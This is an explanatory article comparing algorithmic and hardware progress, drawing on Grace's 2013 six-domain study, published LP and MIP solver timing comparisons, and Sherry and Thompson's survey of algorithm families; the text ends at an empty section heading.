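# How fast algorithms improve: Grace's six domains, Sherry and Thompson's survey, and the linear programming speedups

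## Histories of performance: what Grace found in six domains

Computers may solve a problem faster than they did ten years ago because the machines are quicker or because the methods are better. Three bodies of evidence bear on how much of the gain comes from better methods. Katja Grace collected performance records from six areas of computing in 2013. Developers of optimisation software timed their old programs against their new ones, and a 2010 report by White House advisers made some of their figures famous. Sherry and Thompson surveyed 113 groups of algorithms in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021). Grace's collection is the easiest to start with because it consists mostly of records of how good the best program was in one year and in a later one.

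### The terms

Algorithmic progress means solving the same problem with less computation because the method is better. Hardware progress means running the same program in less time because the machine is better. The usual shorthand for hardware progress is Moore's Law, after Gordon Moore's prediction in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, call it "astonishingly accurate for several decades". Many writers now assume a slower pace. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026), for instance, takes half a doubling a year as its "Moore-like" baseline, which compounds to a factor of 32 in a decade. (Strictly, Moore's Law concerns component counts, and a chip with twice the components doesn't run every program twice as fast. The two-year doubling is a convention,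 and any comparison that uses it shifts if the convention does.)

The speedup factor is the old running time divided by the new running time on the same problem. Suppose a program takes 1,000 seconds. Ten years later, the same program takes 31 seconds on a new machine, a hardware speedup of about 32. A new program takes 125 seconds on the old machine, an algorithmic speedup of 8. Speedups multiply, so it makes sense to compare them by counting doublings. A speedup of 32 is five doublings, and a speedup of 8 is three. The log ratio is the logarithm of the algorithmic speedup divided by the logarithm of the hardware speedup over the same period, here 3/5, or 0.6. A log ratio of 1 means the two contributed equally, and anything above 1 means algorithms contributed more.

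Three types of problem come up repeatedly:

- Boolean satisfiability (SAT) is deciding whether some choice of true and false for its variables makes a logical formula true.
- Linear programming (LP) is finding the best value of a linear objective under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient.
- Mixed-integer programming (MIP) is linear programming in which some variables must be whole numbers.

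A program that handles any instance of such a problem type is a solver.

### How Grace measured progress

Grace wrote *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) as a visiting fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. She expected the most capable minds to be software one day and wanted to know how fast such minds might improve, so she looked at how fast existing algorithms had improved. She called the result "a collection of first glances".

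Grace gathered whatever records of performance existed (competition results, rating lists, tables of records, other people's slides) and measured how quickly performance rose. Where the competitors had all used the same hardware, the whole rise came from better algorithms. Elsewhere she assumed that people had used the best machines of the day, estimated how much faster machines alone would have contributed, and subtracted that. She measured outputs such as speed and accuracy. Data on inputs, such as the number of researchers working on a problem, were too hard to find, so her rates don't show how much effort a given improvement took.

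The estimate of algorithmic progress then depends on how much of the improvement came from better hardware. Hardware accounts for almost none of the measured improvement in SAT, but its share in chess depends almost entirely on how much extra computing power improves play, which nobody knew well.

### SAT: the best data

Since 2002, SAT researchers have held a contest every year or two in which many solvers are run on the same instances and the same machines. The organisers publish the running times, including 78,507 for 2007. Grace used results from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. The instances include industrial problems, handcrafted problems, and problems drawn from random distributions at the limit of what existing solvers can handle.

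Many industrial and handcrafted instances return from one contest to the next. Of the 1,294 such instances in the three contests, Grace could use 189 that appeared in two consecutive contests and that at least one competitor solved. For each, she divided the best time in the later contest by the best time in the earlier one. The ratios were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with a small tail of instances that took much longer than before. Their mean was 0.65, so the best time fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% a year.

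Grace averaged the ratios instead of adding up the running times because the instances differ in difficulty by about six orders of magnitude, and a few very slow ones would dominate any total. The mean ratio corresponds to a bundle of problems on which solvers at first spend equal time. Grace pointed out that this method understates progress, because an instance that some solver happened to solve unusually quickly in the first year gets too much weight and tends to look worse the second time. Her treatment of timeouts probably also understates progress, because the averages leave them out, so an instance that went from unsolved to solved isn't counted.

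The random instances never repeat, so Grace compared distributions of solving times. For each of 25 problem types, she found the best time on every instance and took the 25th and 75th percentiles. The median was useless because about half the formulas are satisfiable, satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas take very different times, and the median varies widely depending on which group it falls in. Solving time fell by 12% a year at the 25th percentile and by 29% a year at the 75th.

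The organisers publish the repeated instances, so developers can tune their solvers to known problems. In response to this concern, Grace said that solvers had improved more on random instances, which are new every year. That is true of her 75th percentile figure but not her 25th, so it only partly answers the concern.

The 2007 and 2009 contests ran on identical processors, but in 2011 the organisers moved to a newer chip with a slower clock, four times the cache and sixteen times the memory. For the repeated instances, the annual reduction was 13% from 2007 to 2009 and 36% from 2009 to 2011. Grace thought the difference was too large for the machines to explain, and she may well be right, but only the 2007–2009 figures are wholly unaffected by hardware changes.

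Progress on SAT also varied with the difficulty of the problem. Repeated instances that initially took under a second improved by 9% a year, those that took 1 to 100 seconds by 14%, and those that took over 100 seconds by 24%. The random types show a stronger version of this pattern at the 25th percentile, where the quickest types got slower and the slowest needed only 12% of their earlier time two years later. The average rate therefore understates progress on hard problems.

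The measured speedup can depend heavily on the choice of instances. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compiled solving times for instances selected to illustrate how fast solvers had improved. One took 1,805 seconds to solve in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a speedup factor of more than 16,000, compared with a competition average of about 1.5 over two years. It is unclear what hardware produced these times, but two years of hardware improvement could not account for a factor of 16,000. Another instance in the collection was not solved by any of the listed solvers, which date from 1994 to 2008.

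### Chess and Go: subtracting the machine

Chess programs, like human players, have Elo ratings, and the difference between two ratings predicts how often the stronger side wins. A 50-point lead gives an expected score of roughly 57%. The top rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list rose by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. L. Stephen Coles had earlier estimated growth of about 40 points a year since 1960.

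These are totals, with better machines included. To remove the machines one has to know how many points a doubling of speed is worth, and Grace found several answers:

- David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that a sixfold speedup lets a program search one level deeper in the tree of moves. In the 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson had played versions of his chess machine BELLE against one another and found about 200 points per level, with smaller gains above a rating of 2,000. Together these come to roughly 77 points per doubling.
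- Forum folklore among chess programmers held that a doubling was worth 60 points.
- Grace's own reading of a change of machines by the Swedish association in 2008 left between 0 and 30.

If hardware speed doubles every two years, it would supply about 39 of the 50 annual points by the first figure, 30 by the second and at most 15 by the third. Algorithms would account for the rest, from about a fifth of the progress to more than two thirds. Grace called the estimates "very noisy" and concluded that hardware accounted for approximately half, which is a reasonable guess from the middle of a wide range.

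The evidence that software improved at all is much stronger. On equal hardware, version 4.1 of the program Rybka rated about 200 points above version 1.1, the best available in 2006. Nearly all of the gain after 2006 came in a single jump around 2008, at the same time as the new machines appeared on the Swedish list.

Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Programs gained about one stone a year over three decades, but unevenly. In the Ing Challenge, which set the best program against strong young players until 2000, the handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, then did not improve for three years. Grace again judged hardware responsible for around half of the progress. In two sets of experiments, doubling the computation added roughly 100 Elo points,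 with diminishing returns. If computation doubled every two years, hardware would supply about 50 points a year, so her judgement holds if a stone is worth about 100 points, though she never states that conversion.

### Factoring, physics and machine learning

Factoring a number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, and RSA encryption relies on this being hard. The records count only general-purpose methods. *Progress in general purpose factoring*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history and prospects of AI, explains that the performance of these methods depends only on the size of the number. Grace found that the record had grown from around 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, or 5.5 digits a year. AI Impacts (2017) later put the growth at about 4.5 digits a year over roughly half a century.

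The number of digits added per year to factoring records doesn't measure algorithmic progress, because the computation behind each record grew too. Processor time, roughly adjusted for processor speed, had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have supplied a factor of about a thousand over twenty years, and the rest would have to come from larger budgets or longer runs. Grace did not try to estimate how much of the gain came from algorithms, since record attempts have no time limit and she could find no good estimate of how fast the work should grow with the number of digits.

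A team factored the 250-digit challenge number RSA-250 in 2020, and in September 2026 Stephen Weis used Anthropic's AI model Claude to factor a 270-digit one (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*). That is an increase of about three digits a year. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, quotes Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the 2020 team, as expecting the 260-digit RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation as RSA-250. At that rate, three more digits take about 1.4 times as much computation, which is almost exactly the yearly gain from hardware whose performance doubles every two years. On a constant budget, then, the records since 2020 would have needed no better algorithm. Budgets were surely not constant, so this is only a plausibility check, but it fits what is known of Weis's method. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, describes the method as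 existing factoring software that Claude helped adapt to graphics processors, and puts the run at ten days and about 30 GPU-years.

Researchers still find better factoring methods. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that DeepMind's agents, working with cryptographers, found a way to factor keys with less computation. This is algorithmic progress in the strict sense, but a table of record digits would not show it until somebody used the method to set a record.

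For physics simulations Grace had one main source, a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy that argued for funding large-scale simulation. Its chart of magnetic fusion codes attributes about as much improvement to software as to hardware. For simulations of spin systems (simple models of magnets), the report attributes three orders of magnitude of improvement between 1970 and 1995 to faster computers and another seven to better algorithms, a log ratio of 2.3. Grace noted that the report appeared to have an agenda and that its examples had likely been selected to display progress.

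Progress in machine learning was measured in accuracy scores, which don't allow this kind of accounting. Reported accuracy at parsing sentences rose from between 60 and 77% in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but had reached only 93.2% by 2008. Speech transcription errors fell only linearly as training data grew exponentially. Grace concluded that gains in percentage accuracy diminished steeply, though she noted that a point gained above 90% may be worth much more than a point gained at 30%. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, has since overturned this conclusion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate of a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms in ten years, compared with 32-fold from Moore's Law, though it finds far smaller algorithmic gains at small computing scales.

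### Does the headline hold?

Grace's main finding was that algorithmic gains had been "roughly fifty to one hundred percent as large as those from hardware progress", or a log ratio of 0.5 to 1. If hardware performance doubles every two years, a method must cut running time by 16% a year to reach the bottom of that range and 29% to reach the top. Grace did not compute log ratios; those in the table are this reference's own calculations, which also assume that hardware performance doubles every two years.

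| Evidence in Grace | Algorithmic gain | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, range in her summary | 5–15% less time a year | 0.1–0.5 |
| SAT, figure in her conclusions | about 10% less time a year | 0.3 |
| SAT, repeated instances, 2007–2009 only | 13% less time a year | 0.4 |
| SAT, repeated instances, 2007–2011 | 19% less time a year | 0.6 |
| SAT, random instances, 25th percentile | 12% less time a year | 0.4 |
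| SAT, random instances, 75th percentile | 29% less time a year | 1.0 |
| MIP solvers | speed doubles every year | 2.0 |
| Spin-system simulations, 1970–1995 | seven orders of magnitude, against three from hardware | 2.3 |

Grace's figures for SAT disagree. Her summary gives 5 to 15% a year and her conclusions give about 10%, but her tables give 12, 19 and 29% a year over the whole period. The summary's figures are all below the headline range, while those in the tables run from somewhat below it to the top of it. MIP is far above the range, because she read the evidence as showing that speed doubled every year.

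Chess, Go and the fusion codes are missing from the table because Grace had no measured algorithmic rate for them, only the judgement that hardware was responsible for about half. That judgement amounts to a log ratio of 1, and the upper end of her range seems to come from it. Factoring and machine learning contribute no ratio. So "fifty to one hundred percent" is a loose summary of a mixed collection and shouldn't be read as an average with error bars. It also depends on the assumed hardware doubling time. If that is 18 months instead of two years, the ratios that use the two-year assumption fall by a quarter, and the ratio for SAT's 19% figure falls from 0.6 to under 0.5. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the headline range "with low confidence", which seems right.

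Grace gave reasons to expect her estimates to be too high. People notice an algorithmic problem partly because algorithms for it have improved fast. Qualities that are easy to measure may also improve faster than vaguer ones that matter more, especially when developers use the measure as a target. For example, it is easier to raise a speech recogniser's score on a fixed test than to widen the range of rooms and accents it can handle. Grace advised readers to trust competitions over retrospective analyses, to prefer problems that somebody singled out early, and in many cases to treat the estimates as optimistic. A commenter in the online discussion of *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* thought the paper had started largely with the domains where data was easiest to obtain.

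The table broadly fits those warnings. The SAT competitions, whose organisers fixed the rules before anyone knew the results, give ratios of 1 or less. The two rows with ratios of 2 or more come from fields that drew attention because they had improved so much. Differences between fields may explain some of this pattern, but the factors of 1.5 and 16,000 both come from SAT, so selection is the likely explanation for that gap. This evidence suggests that the lower half of Grace's range is safer than the upper half for a problem picked without knowledge of its history, although her SAT method errs on the low side.

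Grace also proposed a better test, which was to run historical programs on modern hardware to separate the contributions of algorithms and hardware experimentally. Fichte and colleagues did something close to this for SAT in 2020. They compared twenty-year-old solvers on new machines with new solvers on twenty-year-old machines, and found that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

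## Old and new solvers compared: the linear programming claims

Makers of LP and MIP solvers had already been running historical programs on modern hardware for years when Grace suggested it. They keep old versions and large libraries of real problems, and they time each release against earlier ones. Borndörfer and Grötschel (2012) remarked in *Mathematics of Infrastructure Planning (ADM III)* that they "rarely make" such studies "publicly available", but the best-known claim that algorithms have outpaced Moore's Law is based on the few published timings.

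### How the solvers work

The constraints of a linear program enclose a region of permitted solutions, a many-sided solid with one dimension per variable, and a best solution lies at one of its corners. The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at a corner and moves to a better neighbouring corner until no neighbouring corner is better. The dual simplex method applies the same procedure to a related problem, the dual, which has the same optimal value. Barrier methods, which grew out of a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the interior of the solid and take far fewer steps, but each step requires much more computation. All these methods spend most of their time solving systems of linear equations in which nearly every coefficient is zero. A linear programming solver therefore gets faster by taking fewer steps or by doing less unnecessary arithmetic on the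 zeros.

A MIP solver uses LP as a subroutine. It drops the whole-number requirement and solves the LP that remains. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 3.5, the solver makes two new problems, one with that variable at most 3 and one with it at least 4, and repeats. The LP value of each branch limits how good any whole-number solution inside it can be, so the solver can discard a branch whose limit is worse than a solution it already has. This method is called branch and bound, and the tree of branches can have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Developers have shrunk the tree with cutting planes (extra constraints that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones), heuristics that find good solutions early, and presolving, which simplifies the problem before the search starts.

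These additions can matter more than any amount of speed. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives a tiny problem that reduces to maximising x + y, where 2x + 2y is at most 1 and x and y are whole numbers of either sign. The answer is 0, but the LP value is 0.5. However the solver branches, one variable can rise as the other falls, so some branch always keeps the value 0.5 and the search never ends. Presolving divides the constraint by 2 and rounds its limit down from 0.5 to 0, because x + y must be whole, which solves the problem.

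### The 82-year planning model

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) advised the White House on research policy. Its report *Designing a Digital Future* (2010) argued for more federal spending on computing research and included a sidebar headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". The main example came from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and LP algorithms of 1988 took roughly one minute in 2003, about 43 million times faster. PCAST attributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and a factor of roughly 43,000 to better algorithms. Grötschel also cited an algorithmic improvement by a factor of roughly 30,000 for MIP between 1991 and 2008.

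The log ratio for the planning model is 1.5. Over fifteen years, the algorithms became on average 2.0 times as fast each year, and the hardware 1.6 times as fast.

Grötschel had used the example before, in a January 2009 talk in Seattle that the University of Washington (2009) announced as "Combinatorial Optimization in Action". Grace found it in the slides. The timings seem to come from Robert Bixby, a founder of the solver makers CPLEX and Gurobi. Bixby's slides describe a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002 he started solving it with the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and the run took 29.8 days. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, which is 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

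Bixby's run of 29.8 days, multiplied by 1,000, comes to about 82 years. So Bixby measured the algorithmic factor, and the 82-year figure is almost certainly his run time multiplied by an estimate of how much slower a 1988 computer was. The yearly rates that Grace calculated from Grötschel's slide (2.0 up to 1997 and 2.1 afterward) also match Bixby's three timings.

The estimated hardware speedup depends on which old computer is the baseline. Grötschel (2004), in *OR on OR*, reproduces a table from a 2002 paper by Bixby that compares a server from about 2000 with several machines from the late 1980s. The server was 900 times faster than a Sun workstation, 400 times faster than an Intel 386 PC, 45 times faster than an IBM mainframe and 10 times faster than a Cray supercomputer. Bixby estimated that LP codes had improved by a factor of 960 over the same years. The log ratio is therefore 1.0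 with the workstation as the baseline and 3.0 with the Cray. PCAST's factor of 1,000 fits a workstation or a PC, which is a fair baseline but not the only possible one.

According to Bixby's slides, the planning-model result used Dantzig's primal simplex method, which was by then more than fifty years old. The factor of 43,500 came from implementing a known method better, which counts as algorithmic progress even though it didn't appear as a new theorem. Conversely, Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that his ellipsoid method solves any LP in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. This was a landmark in theory, but Borndörfer and Grötschel list the method as a "total failure" in practice.

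### From one model to a test set

Grace thought the planning model "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups", and Sherry and Thompson later complained that PCAST had generalised from a single example. Bixby's averages support both criticisms. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that between 1988 and 2004 LP algorithms improved by a factor of 3,300 over a set of test models, while machines improved by a factor of 1,600. (The paper misprints the product as 3,300 times 2,000, but its total of 5,280,000 requires 1,600.) The log ratio is 1.1, so by that measure algorithms improved only slightly more than machines. The planning model's algorithmic speedup was about thirteen times the average.

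Even 3,300 slightly overstates the speedup, because it compares the primal simplex method of 1988 with the fastest of primal simplex, dual simplex and barrier for each model. Bixby ran all three to find the fastest, but a user doesn't know beforehand which it will be. He conceded that "one can argue whether this is a legitimate approach". The distortion is probably small, since a user with several processors can start all three at once and stop when one finishes.

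Earlier versions of the figure are similar. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) quotes Bixby's 2002 conclusion that machines and algorithms had each contributed three orders of magnitude. Grötschel's 2004 slides give speedups of 2,360 times from algorithms and 800 times from machines between 1988 and 2000, so the logarithm of the algorithmic speedup is 1.2 times that of the machine speedup. Large models gained most. Between 1997 and 2001, the average speedup was 2.3 times across 677 LP models, but more than 20 times for those with over 500,000 constraints.

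The 2004 figures were accurate, but they came at the peak of LP progress, which then nearly stopped. Bixby wrote in 2012 that there had been "essentially no improvements in the standard LP algorithms" since 2004, and he still reported little progress in his 2015 slides. If hardware speed kept doubling every two years, the log ratio for the period since 1988 had fallen from 1.1 to 0.8 by 2011.

### Where the factor of 30,000 for MIP comes from

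PCAST's MIP figure matches a large test that Bixby ran in late 2007. He recompiled twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, for a set of identical machines. He ran each version on 1,892 real models (1,852 according to his slides and Grace) and stopped any run that reached 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours.

Bixby compared each version with its successor, rather than the oldest with the newest, using the models that at least one of the two had solved. When a version failed to solve a model, he used the time limit as its time. He then took the geometric mean of the ratios of solution times, so a 100-fold speedup on one model and no change on another average to a 10-fold speedup. Multiplying these averages together gave a "projected" speedup of over 29,000 times. Grace's finding that MIP solvers doubled in speed every year rests mainly on the same test.

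Koch and colleagues report that Andrea Lodi, another optimisation researcher, directly compared the solver's 1991 and 2007 versions on 1,734 MIPs and found a mean speedup of 67.9. If hardware speed doubles every two years, that is a log ratio of 0.8, while Bixby's figure for the same solver and period gives 1.9.

The likely reason is the time limit. Suppose the new version solves a model in 10 seconds and the old one would need a century. With a limit of 30,000 seconds, a direct comparison records a speedup of 3,000 at most. The 1991 version solved only 15% of 1,852 models within that limit, against 67% for the 2007 version, so the limit must have lowered many of the measured speedups. Successive versions are closer in speed, so comparisons between them hit the limit less often. But Bixby multiplied speedups that were each measured on a different selection of models, so the product may not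 describe any actual set of problems. The direct figure is surely too low. It is hard to tell whether 29,000 is too high, because checking it would require running the 1991 version to completion.

The progress was also uneven. The dual simplex method matured in the mid-1990s and made one version nearly 5.5 times faster than its predecessor. The largest jump, more than tenfold, came in 1998. Bixby explains that researchers had spent some thirty years developing cutting planes and related ideas, while commercial MIP codes had changed little since the 1970s. The CPLEX developers then set out to include as many of these ideas as possible in one version. A good part of the gain between 1991 and 2007 therefore came from implementing older ideas, so an average over those years overstates how fast people were having new ones.

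Later CPLEX comparisons, also summarised by Koch and colleagues, fit this reading. MIP solving became 12 times faster on average between the 1997 and 2002 versions, a period that includes the jump, or 64% faster a year. Between the 2002 and 2012 versions it became 4.7 times faster, or 17% a year. Bixby's figures for Gurobi are much higher, a factor of 16.2 from its first release in 2009 to version 5.0 in 2012, but they are a company's measurements of its own product. His 2015 slides give 12.8 for the same versions.

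### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

Koch and colleagues ran the most careful of these comparisons. They compared three commercial solvers from around 2001 (CPLEX 7, Xpress 14 and, for LP only, MOSEK 3) with 2019 and 2020 versions of CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress, adding MOSEK and the newer solver COPT for LP. All ran on the same eight-core Intel i7 computer. For each problem, the researchers took the fastest time from any old solver and the fastest from any new one. They call these composites the "virtual best" solvers, because they assume an oracle that always picks the fastest program. This method measures the progress of the whole field, and one vendor's good or bad year can't distort it much.

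To measure the hardware speedup, they borrowed a working Pentium III and ran CPLEX 7 on it and on an i7. The i7 was 21 times faster on average over 33 LP problems, with individual speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. In a second test, on network problems, it was 20 times faster, but this speedup fell by half when other work kept the remaining cores busy.

The algorithm comparison used only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within 24 hours, which left 56 of 60 LPs and 105 of 339 MIPs. The average speedup was about 9 for LP and about 50 for MIP, or 12% and 22% a year. Multiplying by the hardware speedup of 20 gives totals of 180 and 1,000. The ratio of the log of the algorithmic speedup to the log of the hardware speedup is 0.7 for LP and 1.3 for MIP.

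Some individual MIPs improved far more, mostly because the new solvers needed much smaller search trees. One problem took 32 hours and 28,354 nodes with an old solver on the Pentium, but under three seconds and a single node with a new solver on the i7. But old and new solvers both took about two seconds to solve the problem nw04 on the i7, so its entire improvement came from the machine.

A hardware factor of 20 in twenty years is strikingly small. A doubling every two years would give about 1,000. Much of the growth in chips since the early 2000s went into extra cores and new instructions, which an old program can't use without a rewrite. The choice between 20 and 1,000 changes the log ratios a great deal, as the last column of the table shows. (Neither Bixby nor Koch and colleagues computed log ratios; these follow from their factors.)

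| Comparison | Period | Algorithms | Hardware | Log ratio | Log ratio if hardware doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grötschel's planning model (LP) | 1988–2003 | 43,000 | 1,000 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Bixby, LP test set | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1,600 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Bixby, MIP, version by version | 1991–2007 | 29,000 | not given | – | 1.9 |
| Lodi, MIP, oldest against newest | 1991–2007 | 68 | not given | – | 0.8 |
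| Koch and colleagues, LP | 2001–2020 | 9 | 20 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Koch and colleagues, MIP | 2001–2020 | 50 | 20 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

The right hardware factor for someone deciding whether to replace an old solver or an old computer is 20, because that is how much the old solver gained from newer hardware. Grace's SAT results assume the two-year doubling, so they are best compared with the last column. In that column, MIP since 2001 is near the bottom of her range of 0.5 to 1, and LP is below that range.

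The factors of 9 and 50 have known biases in both directions. Developers had tuned the new solvers on public benchmark collections, including the ones in this test. The new solvers could also use all eight cores, while the old ones mostly could not, so some of the apparent software gain depends on better hardware, which makes it hard to divide the credit between the two. In the other direction, the test excluded problems that an old solver could not finish within a day. These were more than two thirds of the MIPs, and the ones on which progress was greatest.

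### Problems the old solvers never finish

For 149 of the 240 benchmark MIPs in MIPLIB 2017 (62%), no old solver finished within 24 hours, even on the i7. The new solvers needed an average of 104 seconds. Koch and colleagues show why these times shouldn't be turned into a speedup.

The usual method is to enter the time limit as the running time of any solver that fails. If the new solver takes 100 seconds and the limit is one hour, the speedup is 36. If the limit is 24 hours, the speedup is 864, although nothing about either solver has changed. Some competitions also multiply each failure by a penalty, to reward solvers that finish more problems. With a penalty of ten, known as PAR10, the same result becomes 8,640. Koch and colleagues applied these rules to their MIPLIB 2017 results:

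| Value entered for a failure | One-hour limit | 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|
| The time limit | 37 | 335 |
| Ten times the limit (PAR10) | 226 | 1,647 |
| A hundred times the limit (PAR100) | 1,374 | 8,125 |

The same runs can yield any speedup from 37 to 8,125, and a longer time limit or a harsher penalty for timeouts would raise it further. Koch and colleagues therefore report two figures instead of combining everything into one, giving a factor of 50 for problems that both generations solved and the share of problems that only the new solvers could solve. Grace's SAT averages avoid this difficulty only because they leave out timeouts.

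LP has much less of this trouble. Given enough memory, the old solvers eventually finished every LP in the test that the new ones could. Very large models are the exception. In 2008 researchers published an LP with 29 million variables that no solver could handle. CPLEX solved it the next year in 139 days, at 56 hours per step, and newer codes later solved it in 16.5 hours on a much larger machine.

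The unsolved MIP problems also affect the comparison with hardware. Extending the old solvers' time limit from two hours to 24 is like giving them a machine twelve times faster, but it added only 14 solved problems, while the new solvers added 234. Faster machines mostly shorten runs that would have finished anyway, so a log ratio of 1.3 understates how much better algorithms helped people whose problems previously couldn't be solved.

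Koch and colleagues expected progress to get harder because each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, though every release still brought significant gains. Their comparison also predates a change in solver hardware. In 2020 none of the leading LP and MIP solvers ran on graphics processors, but *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (2026) includes graphics processors and AI algorithms among the field's newer techniques.

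## Counting steps on paper: Sherry and Thompson's 113 algorithm families

LP and MIP solvers are commercial products, so their makers had a strong incentive to keep improving them. Sherry and Thompson wanted to know how fast algorithms improve in general. Nobody could time every historical algorithm for a hundred different problems, so they instead used published analyses to compare how many steps the earliest and best algorithms for each problem need.

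### How running time grows

Suppose a program needs 0.5(n² + n) steps to put n file names in alphabetical order. That is 500,500 steps for 1,000 names and about 500 billion for a million names. The input grew a thousandfold and the work a millionfold, almost entirely because of the n². Computer scientists therefore drop the 0.5 and the smaller term and write the running time as O(n²). Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, gives the exact definition: a running time T(n) is O(f(n)) if there are positive constants c and n₀ such that T(n) ≤ c·f(n) for all n ≥ n₀. This growth rate is the algorithm's asymptotic complexity. The differences are enormous even with every constant set to 1:

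| Complexity | Steps at n = 1,000 | Steps at n = 1 million | Time for n = 1 million, at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| log n | 10 | 20 | 20 nanoseconds |
| n | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| n log n | 10,000 | 20 million | 20 milliseconds |
| n² | 1 million | 1 trillion | 17 minutes |
| n³ | 1 billion | 10¹⁸ | 32 years |
| 2ⁿ | 10³⁰¹ | 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ | never |

The last row is exponential growth, in which every extra element of input multiplies the work. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares it to guessing the combination of a lock. A lock with four ten-digit dials has 10,000 combinations, few enough for a thief to try them all, but a lock with fifty dials has 10⁵⁰.

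The number of steps can also depend on which input of size n the algorithm gets. Insertion sort takes about n steps on a list that is already in order but about n² in general, while merge sort takes about n log n on any list. Worst-case analysis counts the steps on the input that takes the most, and by that measure merge sort is better. Sherry and Thompson used worst-case complexity because it requires no assumptions about which inputs are typical and papers on new algorithms report it more often than any other measure.

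### Choosing the families

An algorithm family is the set of algorithms that solve the same problem. The comparison sorting family, for example, has 18 members in the survey, including merge sort. To find important families, Sherry and Thompson looked at the courses at 20 leading computer science departments and picked 11 subfields that most of the departments taught. They then took one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, which gave them 57 textbooks because some subfields had none in the early decades. They kept the problems that the textbook authors had treated as important, dropped classroom exercises such as the Tower of Hanoi, and traced the remaining problems through 1,137 research papers. This produced 113 families with an average of eight algorithms each.

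This textbook sample is much better than a handful of famous successes. Textbooks include problems on which nobody has made progress for decades, and older textbooks cover what seemed important before anyone knew which algorithms would improve. The sample still favours well-studied problems.

Sherry and Thompson included only exact algorithms, which guarantee a correct or optimal answer, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case asymptotic complexity. The average family had 1.44 such improvements after its first algorithm. Most of the published algorithms therefore don't count as improvements, although some may well have been faster in practice.

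Sherry and Thompson's hardware baseline is SPECInt, a standard benchmark of processor performance, for 1978 to 2017. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of the survey, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold. Over 39 years that is about 32% a year, or a doubling every two and a half years, somewhat slower than the two years usually assumed.

### From step counts to yearly rates

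The survey rests on two formulas. For an old algorithm i and a new algorithm j,

improvement = operationsᵢ(n) / operationsⱼ(n)

yearly improvement = (operationsᵢ(n) / operationsⱼ(n))^(1/t) − 1

where n is the problem size and t is the number of years.

The maximum subarray problem shows how they work. Given a list of n numbers, some of them negative, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977. Brute force adds up every stretch from scratch. There are about n²/2 stretches, each up to n numbers long, so the work grows as n³. Grenander soon found an n² method. In 1978 Shamos reduced the work to n log n by splitting the list in half, and in 1982 Kadane found a method that takes only n steps. It reads the list once, keeps track of the best sum ending at the current number, and starts over whenever the running sum falls below zero.

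Going from n³ steps to n is an improvement by a factor of n², so the same change in algorithm is a millionfold improvement for a problem of size n = 1,000 and a trillionfold improvement at n = 1 million.

The yearly rate also depends on t. If t covers the five years from the first algorithm to the last improvement, a trillion-fold improvement is about 25,000% a year. If t runs from 1977 to 2019, when the survey's data end, the rate is 93%. At n = 1,000, the two rates are about 1,500% and 39%.

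Sherry and Thompson say only that the rate is "over t years" and that years before 1940 don't count, so that methods from ancient Greece don't get a rate near zero. Later papers from the same group seem to define t differently from one another. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured from the first algorithm "until the current best performing one", which sounds like the five-year version. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) defined t as the number of years since the problem's first algorithm.

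Sherry and Thompson probably used the longer period in their 2021 survey. They describe the families that improved by more than 1,000% a year as having an exponential speedup, and the five-year period would put maximum subarray in that group, although its running time was never exponential. Kadane's method can't be improved asymptotically, because any method must at least read the list. But if the period runs to the present, the yearly rate of improvement still falls every year, and by 2030 the rate at n = 1,000 will be 30%, just below the hardware average.

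### How the families compare with hardware

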